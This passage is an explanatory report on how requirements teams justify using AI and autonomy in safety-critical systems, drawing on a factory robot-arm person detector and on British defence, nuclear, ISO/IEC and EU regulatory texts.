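# Justifying an AI function and its degree of autonomy in the requirements for safety-critical systems

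## Background: AI functions, autonomy and safety arguments

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as flight controls, a reactor shutdown system, an infusion pump or a power press. In the requirements stage, before anyone designs the system, a team settles what it must do, where it will work and how safely it must behave. If a function involves artificial intelligence (AI), or a machine that acts on its own, the team may have to explain why the function needs AI when conventional logic might do, and why the machine should act with little or no human approval.

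*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026), by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, illustrates both questions with a fixed robot arm in an open area of a factory, where trained workers and driverless carts move around. The arm must stop when a person comes near, but it should keep working when a cart does, because the team does not count a collision between the two machines as a safety hazard. Factories usually protect people with a cage or a light barrier (a set of beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts them), and they often run the robot well below its possible speed. A plain light barrier can't tell a person from a cart, so the arm would stop for every passing cart. Kurzidem and colleagues propose a person detector trained on data instead.

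To justify the AI, the team has to find out whether something simpler, such as electronic tags on the carts or a different floor layout, could distinguish carts from people well enough. To justify the autonomy, it has to explain why the detector should stop the arm directly instead of alerting a supervisor. The team assumed a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so the worker would cover more than three metres if a supervisor took two seconds to read an alert and press a button. This explanation hardly depends on how the detector works, so a light barrier would also need to stop the arm directly.

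### From hazard to requirement to design

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is the hazard, and the risk combines the likelihood that someone slips on it with how badly they would be hurt.

The analysis starts from the operating context, meaning the places, conditions, people and tasks for which the team specifies the system. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a retirement home or in a factory. The hazards differ between the two settings even if the hardware is identical. The team then looks for hazardous scenarios, decides how the system will stay safe in normal operation and after failures, and writes safety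 requirements. Designers divide those requirements among the components. If someone discovers a failure during design, the team may have to return to the requirements.

The risk assessment for the robot arm produced one top-level requirement, that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. Kurzidem and colleagues split this requirement into sub-goals, some for physical safeguards and some for the trained detector, but found the split difficult. They think nobody can write a complete specification for such a model at the outset, so they refine it over repeated rounds of data collection, training and testing.

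Machinery designers also follow an order of preference, described in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022). They first try to remove the hazard, for instance by fitting a weaker motor. If that is not enough, they add a protective device, and they use warnings to the user only as a last step. A trained person detector is a protective device, so a change to the basic design may make it unnecessary. However, a gripper made safer by always moving slowly is less productive, whereas one that slows down only when a person is close keeps most of its output.

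Naming a technology in the requirements, such as a trained detector, soon determines sensor positions, lighting, computing hardware, a data collection campaign and the kind of evidence the assessor will need. The cost of reversing such a choice is less certain than engineers tend to assume. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) studied hardware and software systems like those in large spacecraft or military aircraft. Taking the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements stage as 1 unit, they found that the same error cost 3 to 8 units to fix during design, 21 to 78 during integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500 during operation.

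In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently take more effort than early ones. They also traced nearly every citation of the rule back to a small group of old sources. Their sample was limited to software projects run under the same development method. For a machine with sensors, guards and a floor layout, the NASA estimate is the closer match, although the top of its last range is about fifty times the bottom. Neither group measured the cost of replacing a trained model with conventional logic late in a project. The argument for deciding early should therefore rest on the hardware, data and evidence that depend on the choice, rather than on a multiplier.

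### What makes an AI function different

An AI function is one whose behaviour comes mainly from a model trained on data rather than from rules that people wrote. The alternative is conventional logic, which covers explicitly programmed rules, control laws, physical models, lookup tables and hard-wired devices. A diagnostic program with a thousand handwritten rules is therefore conventional logic, however sophisticated it seems. Adler and Klaes likewise exclude an interpretable expert system from "AI", but the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act included expert systems, so it helps for a team to state its definition.

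Three properties of trained models matter for the justification. The most basic is that nobody has written their behaviour down as rules. Kurzidem and colleagues call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful exactly where people cannot give a formal specification, such as a definition of a human in terms of sensor readings. The training data then serve as the specification, so a reviewer has no programmed rule to compare with the requirement.

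A trained model's errors are also statistical. It gets some fraction of its inputs wrong, and these errors can't be traced to a single line of code. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate for common tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. In a conventional program, by contrast, a faulty rule fails whenever its conditions recur, and an engineer who finds it can correct it.

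*AI-based assistance system for dimension saws* (Seifen, 2024) describes a panel saw with cameras and a trained hand detector. IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers' association DGUV, evaluated the saw. It passed its type examination, but IFA classed the detector as an assistance system rather than a protective device. A protective device would have needed proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA holds that nobody can supply that proof for machine learning. The saw therefore had to keep its ordinary blade guard.

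The remaining property is dependence on data. Engineers know how well a model performs only under conditions that resemble its training and test data. Kurzidem and colleagues specified limits for the robot hall's lighting, airborne particles, backgrounds and speed of human movement, and used them to decide what data to collect. If the workers later change to bulky winter coats, the detector may get worse even though the software is unchanged. A good test result from another factory is weak evidence unless that factory resembles this one.

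### AI and autonomy are separate

A system is autonomous if it acts within stated limits without prior human approval of each action. It is semi-autonomous if it does some steps without approval but a person must approve, perform or take over others. Neither definition requires the system to use AI. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London as an autonomous system with a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off its tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic.

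| | The machine acts without prior approval | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional logic** | A light barrier stops a press when a hand breaks the beam | A pressure alarm sounds at a fixed threshold, and an operator decides whether to close the valve |
| **AI function** | A trained person detector stops a robot arm | An image classifier marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a radiographer judges them |

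The panel saw belongs in the same cell as the robot arm, despite the name "assistance system". According to *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), a note from BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the building trade, the blade drops within 50 to 210 milliseconds when a hand is in acute danger, which is too fast for anyone to approve the action. The word "assistance" reflects how little the assessors were prepared to rely on the detector, not who makes the decision.

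Adler and Klaes combine the two properties in the term "autonomous system", which they use for a system that adapts closely to its situation, depends little on an operator, and contains software that people can hardly interpret. This definition suits a paper about the combined problem, but in a justification it would leave the light barrier without a category and hide the fact that AI and autonomy need separate reasons. A draft international specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is closer to the division in the table. According to the summary in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), developers first classify how the system uses AI, from automated decisions inside a safety system down to no effect on safety. They then separately classify the technology by how far existing techniques suffice to develop and review it.

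The table also helps a team see what it must justify when it proposes a change. Replacing a light barrier with a trained detector adds AI to a function that was already autonomous, so the new argument mostly concerns AI. The team must still recheck whether the device should act alone, because the detector makes different errors. Allowing the image classifier to clear scans without a radiographer adds autonomy, which the original reasons for using AI do not justify.

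### ALARP and safety integrity levels

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), not to eliminate it. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so a measure can be compulsory even when they outweigh its benefit. In HSE's examples of the extremes, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would plainly be proportionate.

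Most real decisions fall somewhere between, and HSE says that no simple formula settles them. Inspectors usually compare the employer's measures with recognised good practice. New technology may have no such practice, and the employer then has to weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles. Many teams that propose an AI function are in this position. In June 2025 HSE said that it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it had issued to inspectors in 2001.

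ALARP concerns how far to reduce a risk, while a safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how dependably a safety function must work. The levels come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and run from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which reproduces the standards body's explanation, states that a level belongs to a safety function and not to a system or any part of one. Strictly, then, "SIL 2" can describe a function such as "stop the arm when a person enters", but not the camera that helps perform it.

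For functions that the plant calls on only rarely, the scale measures failures per demand. SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and SIL 4 between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If a chemical plant needs its overpressure shutdown once a year, the shutdown would fail about once a decade at the weak end of SIL 1 and about once in ten thousand years at the weak end of SIL 4. Developers must also work more rigorously at higher levels.

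Adler and Klaes compare the SIL 4 target with the usual misclassification rates and find even the best of those rates ten times too high. The comparison is useful but rough, because a misclassification rate counts single inputs, whereas a person walking towards a robot gives the detector many chances to spot them, and its mistakes on successive images are likely to be related. Adler and Klaes also note that the standards apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults. The standards treat every software fault as systematic and counter it with development measures designed for programmed software, so a good test score does not translate into a SIL. The lowest level may still be within reach. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), Invanta announced SIL 1 certification for an AI camera sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone, though this is the manufacturer's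 own account.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for the trained component of an emergency brake that protects pedestrians. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the parts of a safety case in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl. An invented fragment for the robot arm illustrates these parts.

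- **Claim:** a statement that is true or false and needs support. "In the hall as specified, the arm stops before it can strike a person." A claim such as "the system is safe" is too vague to test, so the team breaks it down until evidence can bear on each piece.
- **Evidence:** the facts offered in support, here the records of several thousand test approaches and the measured stopping time of the arm.
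- **Argument:** the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The people, clothing and lighting in the tests match those in the hall, and detection and stopping together take less time than a person needs to reach the arm.
- **Defeater:** a specific reason to doubt the claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. "Everyone in the tests walked upright, but maintenance staff often crouch."

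The crouching objection is an undercutting defeater, meaning that the claim may still be true but the tests no longer give enough reason to believe it. A log of the arm moving into a crouching worker would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim false. The team can meet the objection with further tests, or by keeping maintenance staff out while the arm has power. Bloomfield and colleagues also list doubts about the case itself, such as untreated hazards or its writers' personal bias.

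The need for AI and the need for autonomy can be separate claims in the case, each with its own evidence and defeaters. Suppose a trial showed that tags on the carts distinguish them from people as well as the trained detector does. This would rebut the claim that the hall needs AI, but would not affect the claim that the arm must stop without waiting for approval.

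## What regulators and standards ask a project to justify

Regulators ask about human oversight far more often than they ask why a project chose AI. European Union law, for example, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible, but not to explain why conventional logic would be inadequate. British defence policy contains the clearest request for that explanation, but only as a recommendation. An assessor may still ask for it under general safety law, because an employer who must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) has to consider safer options.

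A law binds everyone within its scope, whereas a ministry's internal policy binds its staff, who pass its requirements on to suppliers through contracts. Technical standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Under guidance, a team may use a different approach if it can justify the choice.

### Defence: the choice of AI

The British Ministry of Defence sets its rules for AI in JSP 936, one of its Joint Service Publications. Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a directive for all ministry staff and applies from the earliest point at which someone sees a possible use for AI. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff are to follow as far as they can. According to a cover note, many supporting tools are still in development, and teams that cannot yet meet a requirement are to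 understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry counts expert systems and fuzzy logic as AI, so JSP 936 can cover a program whose behaviour comes entirely from handwritten rules.

Because AI can behave unpredictably and opaquely, the Ministry of Defence asks in paragraph 28 for a judgement that weighs the risk of adopting it against the use of existing technologies. For every AI component with a risk rating of major or above, teams should record the reasons for that judgement and agree them at the appropriate level.

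Paragraph 139 gives an engineering reason for the same request. In conventional software, engineers trace each system requirement to high-level software requirements, which describe what the program must do, then to low-level ones, which describe how it will do so, and finally to the code and tests. With machine learning, the trace often breaks at the low level because nobody has written down the detailed behaviour. This makes it hard to show that the software meets the system requirement, so the ministry concludes that major and higher-risk systems need a recorded argument for using AI over other approaches.

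The ministry rates ethical risks as minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, and the rating determines who must approve a project. The part of the ministry that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks need oversight from department-wide bodies, and severe or critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Teams rate the likelihood and impact of the risk that remains once controls are working. If a team applies this scale to paragraph 28, an effective guard could lower a component's rating to moderate, and the recommendation to record a reason for using AI would no longer apply.

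JSP 936 does not include a procedure for deciding whether to use AI. Paragraph 135 lists the aims of the planning stage, such as checking that algorithms and data will meet the system's requirements and deciding how to monitor the model in service. That stage starts after someone has confirmed that AI is the right solution. The lifecycle chapter has no earlier step or criteria for confirming this, so the team has to supply both.

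The passage on requirements that follows also takes the choice as settled. Four of its demands are compulsory:

- The team must carry out a hazard analysis for hazards that the AI introduces, including failures in the data if the system uses machine learning.
- It must send any new hazards back to the system-level safety process, which turns them into further requirements.
- It must describe the operating context in the high-level requirements, including how the training and test data are distributed.
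- If the system learns a behaviour that nobody can break down into low-level requirements, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

The ministry recommends, but does not require, that teams state performance requirements clearly and explain how they will verify each one. These steps come after the choice of AI, but the hazard analysis is useful for checking that choice. In the factory with the robot arm, a trained detector might miss a crouching worker, whereas a light barrier stops the arm when anything breaks the beam. A hazard that exists only because of the AI should count against it in any comparison with the alternatives.

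When AI replaces or works alongside existing software or human decision-making, JSP 936 also requires the team to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the Ministry of Defence suggests a principle called "globally at least equivalent", meaning that the new arrangement should perform at least as well overall as the old one. In its example, AI plans vehicle routes that people used to plan, and the risk of failure should be no greater than before. Meeting such a target shows that the change does no harm, but it doesn't justify the change, because the existing arrangement also meets the target.

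The ministry's one outright prohibition is on using AI where imprecise requirements, poor traceability, excessive complexity or unpredictable behaviour make assurance difficult and present too much risk. The ministry sets no threshold for "too much".

### Defence: the human role

The duties concerning people are firmer. Paragraph 124 calls function allocation critical for systems in which people and AI work as a team, and paragraph 125 requires the project team to analyse how it divides functions between them in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The Ministry of Defence wants this analysis to provide evidence that the project complies with the ministry's ethical principles, and to ensure that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. The analysis must also establish what people contribute to safety, performance and resilience, and how the design helps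 them. Its results feed into safety cases and legal reviews.

For each context of use, the team must also state where people are involved and who is accountable, and must review this if the context changes. The ministry calls its overall standard meaningful human control. People can exercise that control at many points in the lifecycle, for instance by setting limits before a mission, so they need not approve each action to meet the standard. The ministry describes an autonomous system as one that can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight.

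Paragraph 125 leaves a gap in the argument for autonomy because the ministry's list does not include the reasons for acting without approval. A team could show that a named commander sets the limits, understands the system and answers for its effects, and still not explain why an operator should not approve each action. A good allocation analysis will probably raise that question.

### The toolkit's opening questions

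Part 2 of JSP 936 is a guidance toolkit for assessing ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a training website created in collaboration with Dstl, says that Part 2 is not available to the general public. Another page on the site, *How can the MOD AI Principles help me*, reproduces the toolkit's five opening questions.

The first question is what the team is trying to achieve. The answer should cover the overall purpose, the military effect or business function, and whether the AI will enhance or replace existing capabilities or provide new ones. It should also name any human decisions that the AI will replace, support or inform. The second question is why the team is using AI. The team briefly describes the benefits over other approaches, including existing ones, and states which alternatives, if any, it has considered. The remaining questions cover who is affected, where the system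 will be used, and how it might fail. The question about failure also covers the likely effect of not using the capability.

According to *How can the MOD AI Principles help me*, teams need not answer everything at once. They start an evidence log and add to it as they collect data. The page also advises them to consider the risks of the activity itself before the risks and benefits of using AI for it. This is good practice for any requirements team because it separates the dangers of the task from those of the technology.

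The second question is the closest thing in these defence texts to a direct request for a justification, but it is easy to satisfy. A project could answer its last part completely by saying that it considered no alternatives. The first question covers which human decisions the AI will replace, but not why it should replace them. A reviewer who wants a real comparison has to ask for the evidence behind each answer.

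Both parts may change soon. The ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review by November 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), the head of its AI and autonomy unit told an advisory panel that the strategic approach to AI needed a refresh.

### Military aviation

The Military Aviation Authority regulates British defence aviation. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers equipment that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The notice is guidance, although it repeats some compulsory wording from JSP 936 on performance targets. The Authority wants developers to consider carefully whether to use AI in safety-related systems, but it does not ask for a written comparison with conventional logic.

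The Military Aviation Authority's main advice is to make the aircraft depend less on the AI. Designers can add a safety monitor, built with traditional techniques, that bounds the behaviour of the whole system. For early applications, the Authority recommends training methods such as supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled) with large, high-quality datasets. The model should then stay fixed and work only in a defined operating context. The Authority expects significant difficulty in certifying safety functions that adapt in service. Applicants for certification should agree their approach to assurance with the Authority, which also recommends early contact for drones that need no certificate. If an adaptive function on such a drone leaves a gap in the evidence, possible remedies include manual overrides and "kill" switches.

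If the aircraft can lose an AI function without danger, the function is easier to accept, but its benefit may then be better performance or lower workload rather than safety. A team that relies on a monitor to limit the consequences of failure should say which of these benefits it is claiming.

### Nuclear installations

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to its disclaimer, the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, but it gives a good idea of what a nuclear assessor is likely to ask.

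The regulators appeal to the established engineering principle of using the most appropriate technology and keeping it as simple as possible, so that people can analyse how it fails. They warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. They also expect some uses to be very hard to justify because the consequences of failure are so severe. Their example of a use that could be much easier to justify is a glove box, a sealed enclosure in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If AI could take over the handling, the added risk of damage to the enclosure might be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose.

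In a joint paper, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sort AI systems by how significant a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. The most demanding case is a system whose failure would be serious and whose output people cannot check in a reasonable time. In that case, the regulators say, either the AI must work properly or more robust components must contain its failures. They add that nobody has a method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component, which makes it hard to demonstrate that the AI will work properly.

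An AI system's failure can also affect safety indirectly. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should. An operator who looked only at the AI's direct connection to safety equipment would miss this effect.

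The regulators suggest that developers describe which functions they give to the AI, how people interact with it, and whether they can intervene. Each function given to a machine may create a monitoring task for a person, and the plan should include that task. The regulators call a reactor protection system that trips at a fixed limit "automation", and they reserve "autonomy" for responses to situations that nobody programmed in advance. JSP 936 makes a similar distinction. Such a trip acts without prior approval whatever the team calls it, so the team should state what it means by "autonomous" before it describes a function that way.

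Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applied these ideas to proposed systems in a sandbox, a series of discussions in which regulators and companies examine an innovation before anyone applies for permission. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises the results but is not a formal regulatory position. The project covered weld inspection and radioactive waste, and all its models were trained on labelled examples.

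At present a radiographer examines X-ray images of welds for pores and other defects. In the proposal, one trained model would separate clear images from those with defects, and another would decide which defects need action. The radiographer would then review every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones. The companies aim to meet the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects at a 95% confidence level. Most wrongly cleared images would never reach a person, so the proposal changes the degree of autonomy as well as the technology.

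In one of the waste projects, a model would pick out certain items to sort, and a separate non-AI detector would check their radioactivity. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong category, while the model detects about 80% of the items. The companies want to sort faster and keep the error count at zero. Since the manual process is better at detection, they have to justify using AI by other benefits, such as speed, reduced exposure of workers and lower cost. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has estimated savings of more than £400 million if sites across its estate adopt autonomous sorting. The safety case would also have to show where items the model misses end up, because a radiation check on the items it finds would not necessarily catch them.

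Annex 2 of the report contains the most explicit treatment of AI in a safety case. Site operators should work out the AI's role from the whole concept of operation, including the people who supervise it, the requirements it has to meet, and any further layers of defence. Their risk assessments should compare AI with other options over the whole life of the system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation acknowledges that this is difficult, because there is little operating experience to base a comparison on, and when requirements are incomplete, assessors have no clear reference for what counts as a failure. AI may also bring new risks, such as putting waste in the wrong category.

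ONR asks for clearly defined roles and decision limits in human oversight. Users need to know what the AI is doing, what it cannot do, and when to intervene. ONR also names difficulties that a diagram of roles tends to omit, including fatigue, lapses of attention and urgent handovers. It adds that people may lose the skills they would need if the AI became unavailable.

The report is not binding, but the duty to reduce risks ALARP is. If a conventional option would leave less risk at a reasonable cost, an operator who chooses AI will struggle to show that the risk is ALARP. If both options leave the same risk, ALARP allows the operator to choose AI for its speed or cost.

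### Functional safety standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of design techniques. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Engineers sometimes read this entry as a ban on AI, but it is not one. Developers who use a technique marked "not recommended" should explain their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

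This is close to a duty to justify AI, but the entry covers only AI that helps a system predict or correct its own faults. The table has no entry for a trained detector that performs the safety function itself. Such a detector conflicts with other parts of the standard because, as Adler and Klaes argued, the development measures assume software that people have programmed. The standard also allows a person to form part of a safety-related system, so a team that counts on an operator's action to reduce risk has to support that claim as it would for a device.

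ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, deals directly with AI and functional safety, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It was still a draft when the 2026 paper on hydrogen dispersion described it, so a contract that cites it should name the version. Both documents classify an AI element by its use and its technology. A developer whose AI element receives an unfavorable classification may look for something simpler, but the scheme does not include a comparison of AI with conventional logic.

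For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a provisional standard that it later converts to a full standard or withdraws. The specification covers safety arguments for AI elements, the selection of AI technologies and protective architectures, data, testing, and monitoring in use. It applies once a manufacturer has decided to use AI, and the selection it describes is mainly between ways of building the AI element. None of these four texts contains a general requirement to justify preferring AI.

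### European Union law

The EU's AI Act (2024) binds companies that place AI systems on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in certain regulated products, in road traffic management, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It leaves most of the detail for aircraft and road vehicles to separate legislation.

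Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
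- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The panel saw, for example, has to drop its blade too fast for anyone to approve it first. People would have to oversee a high-risk function of this kind by understanding its limits, watching for faults and taking the machine out of service. The provider must show that this oversight is effective, but need not show that acting without approval is better than asking a person first.

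The EU AI Act does not require anyone to justify choosing AI over conventional logic. The closest requirement is that providers record their key design choices, and the reasons for them, in the technical documentation. These are choices about the AI system itself, such as its general logic and design trade-offs, so a provider could comply fully without having considered a non-AI alternative such as a light barrier.

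The high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires designers to try removing a hazard before adding a protective device. A designer may therefore have to explain why a machine needs a protective device, but not why that device contains a trained model. The manufacturer must have an outside body assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The wording leaves it open to argument whether this covers a model that stops learning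 before delivery.

The Regulation also limits autonomy. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Autonomous mobile machinery needs, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine or send it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when that function is inactive. Because the Omnibus amended the AI Act, a machine builder should check the consolidated texts to see which law imposes each oversight duty.

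### The demands compared

| Text | Does it bind? | Reason for choosing AI | Human oversight and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 Part 1 | Yes, for ministry staff; suppliers through contracts | Recommended in writing for major risks and above | Compulsory analysis of function allocation and accountability |
| Toolkit questions in *How can the MOD AI Principles help me* | No, guidance | Asks for benefits and any alternatives considered | Asks which human decisions the AI replaces, supports or informs |
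| Military Aviation Authority notice | No, guidance | No written comparison; advises careful consideration and less reliance on AI | Suggests overrides and "kill" switches for some drones |
| Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper | No, and it disclaims being guidance | Favours the simplest suitable technology | Suggests describing roles and the ability to intervene |
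| Office for Nuclear Regulation sandbox report | No, but the ALARP duty behind it does | Expects a comparison with other options over the system's life | Expects defined roles and decision limits |
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Only through a law, regulator or contract | Only for AI fault correction at SIL 2 and above | Any claim that relies on a person needs support |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and draft TS 22440 | No for the report; the specification only if a contract or regulator adopts it | No general duty; both classify the AI element | Classification takes account of how the system uses the AI |
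| ISO/PAS 8800 | Only through a contract or regulator | No general duty | No general duty to justify autonomy |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | No duty | Duty to make effective oversight possible; no duty to justify autonomy |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | No duty | Limits on task and movement; supervision of autonomous mobile machinery where relevant |

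## Stating the need before choosing a technology

Most of these texts apply to projects that have already chosen AI. To explain that choice, a team first has to describe the need in a way that would allow for a fence, a light barrier or a trained model. "The system shall use a neural network to detect people" is a bad start because a supplier could comply with a network that misses half the workers. It prescribes a technology without stating where the system will work, how many people it may miss or why it should detect them.

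The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), advises engineers not to state an implementation unless they have a rationale for constraining the design. INCOSE's *Writing Good Requirements* gives the example of a requirement to provide a database. The users needed to trace and sort requirements and add attributes to them. If something simpler can do that, requiring a database constrains the design unnecessarily.

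NASA's requirements checklist suggests asking why a requirement is needed. In the factory with the robot arm, the team wants a neural network to detect people so that the arm stops before hitting them. The arm needs to stop because the risk assessment requires that a forceful collision be improbable. Detecting people is already part of a solution, because a fence protects workers without detecting them.

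### From a shortfall to a requirement

The team first names the harm or shortfall. In the robot hall, the two candidates are injury to a worker from the arm and the stops that an ordinary light barrier would trigger for every passing cart. "We lack an intelligent detection capability" is not a shortfall, because it only means that the proposed solution is missing.

Next, the team measures the baseline, meaning the present system or the best available non-AI option. Suppose the hall already has a light barrier, and a log shows that carts interrupt it 40 times per shift and stop the arm for 30 seconds each time. The baseline loss is then 20 minutes per shift. The log should cover every shift and season, and it should record the cause of each stop and how often workers bypass the barrier, because bypassing it reduces the protection it provides in practice.

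Serious accidents are harder to measure because they are rare. If no accidents occur in *n* hours, and the risk is constant and independent over time, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 3/*n* per hour. Two years without an injury, or 8,000 operating hours, would therefore show only that the rate is probably below one injury per 2,700 hours. The team has to supplement such a record with near misses, equipment failure data and tests of the existing safeguards. For the same reason, a report of zero errors, like the one for manual waste sorting in the British nuclear sandbox, is of little use without the number of items checked.

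The team then states the required improvement, for example that stops for carts should total no more than 5 minutes per shift. The team should base this figure on what the factory needs. If it comes from a demonstration of the proposed model, it may be a figure that only that model can meet.

The need statement also records who needs the improvement and who agreed to the figure. INCOSE defines a need statement as an agreed expectation, so a need without an owner is incomplete. Here the workers need protection and the production manager needs the arm to keep moving. A company may also want experience with AI. That can be a legitimate aim, but the team should record it as the company's aim, not as a need of the robot hall.

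Finally, the team separates safety needs from productivity needs. A requirement for "safe and efficient operation" would hide that the light barrier already protects the workers and that its weakness is lost production. The case for a trained detector in this hall is therefore mainly about productivity. If the team believes that frequent stops tempt workers to bypass the barrier, it can also claim a safety benefit, but it needs the bypass records to support this.

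The rewritten safety requirement might read as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

> While the arm has power, under the hall conditions listed in the context sheet, the robot cell shall keep the contact force between the arm and a person below 150 newtons, with no more than one failure in 10 million operating hours.

The context sheet would list the lighting, clothing, postures, walking speeds and tasks for which the requirement holds. The force limit is the performance target, and the last clause is the tolerable failure rate. For a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year, that rate means one failure in 2,500 years. No trial could show this directly, because it would have to run for about 30 million hours without a failure. The team will later have to divide the requirement into parts it can test, such as stopping time and missed approaches.

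A separate productivity requirement would limit stops for carts to 5 minutes per shift. Neither mentions a neural network, so the team can score a fence, tags on the carts and a trained detector against the same two requirements.

### Complete rules or only examples

Once the team has written down the need, it can test the function's specifiability by asking whether people could write complete rules for it or could only collect examples of correct behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define a complete specification as one that allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification rules out some outputs but can leave several possible.

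Limiting a pressure passes the test because an engineer can write rules for a relief valve that cover every combination of sensor reading and valve position. For example, the valve opens at 10 bar, closes at 9 bar, keeps its position in between and opens if the sensor fails. Choosing 10 bar takes knowledge of the vessel, but a reviewer can then check every case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes writing safety specifications as routine in the design of automated controllers, but increasingly difficult when systems work in general, open-ended settings.

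In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues examined how such systems fit the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Anti-lock brakes and stability control rely on physical models of the car's motion, and they consider these models complete enough to yield a full technical specification. A system that reacts to traffic also has to interpret what other road users are doing and predict what they will do next. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that models of this behaviour will never be complete enough to prevent the system from ever misbehaving, however good sensors and computers become.

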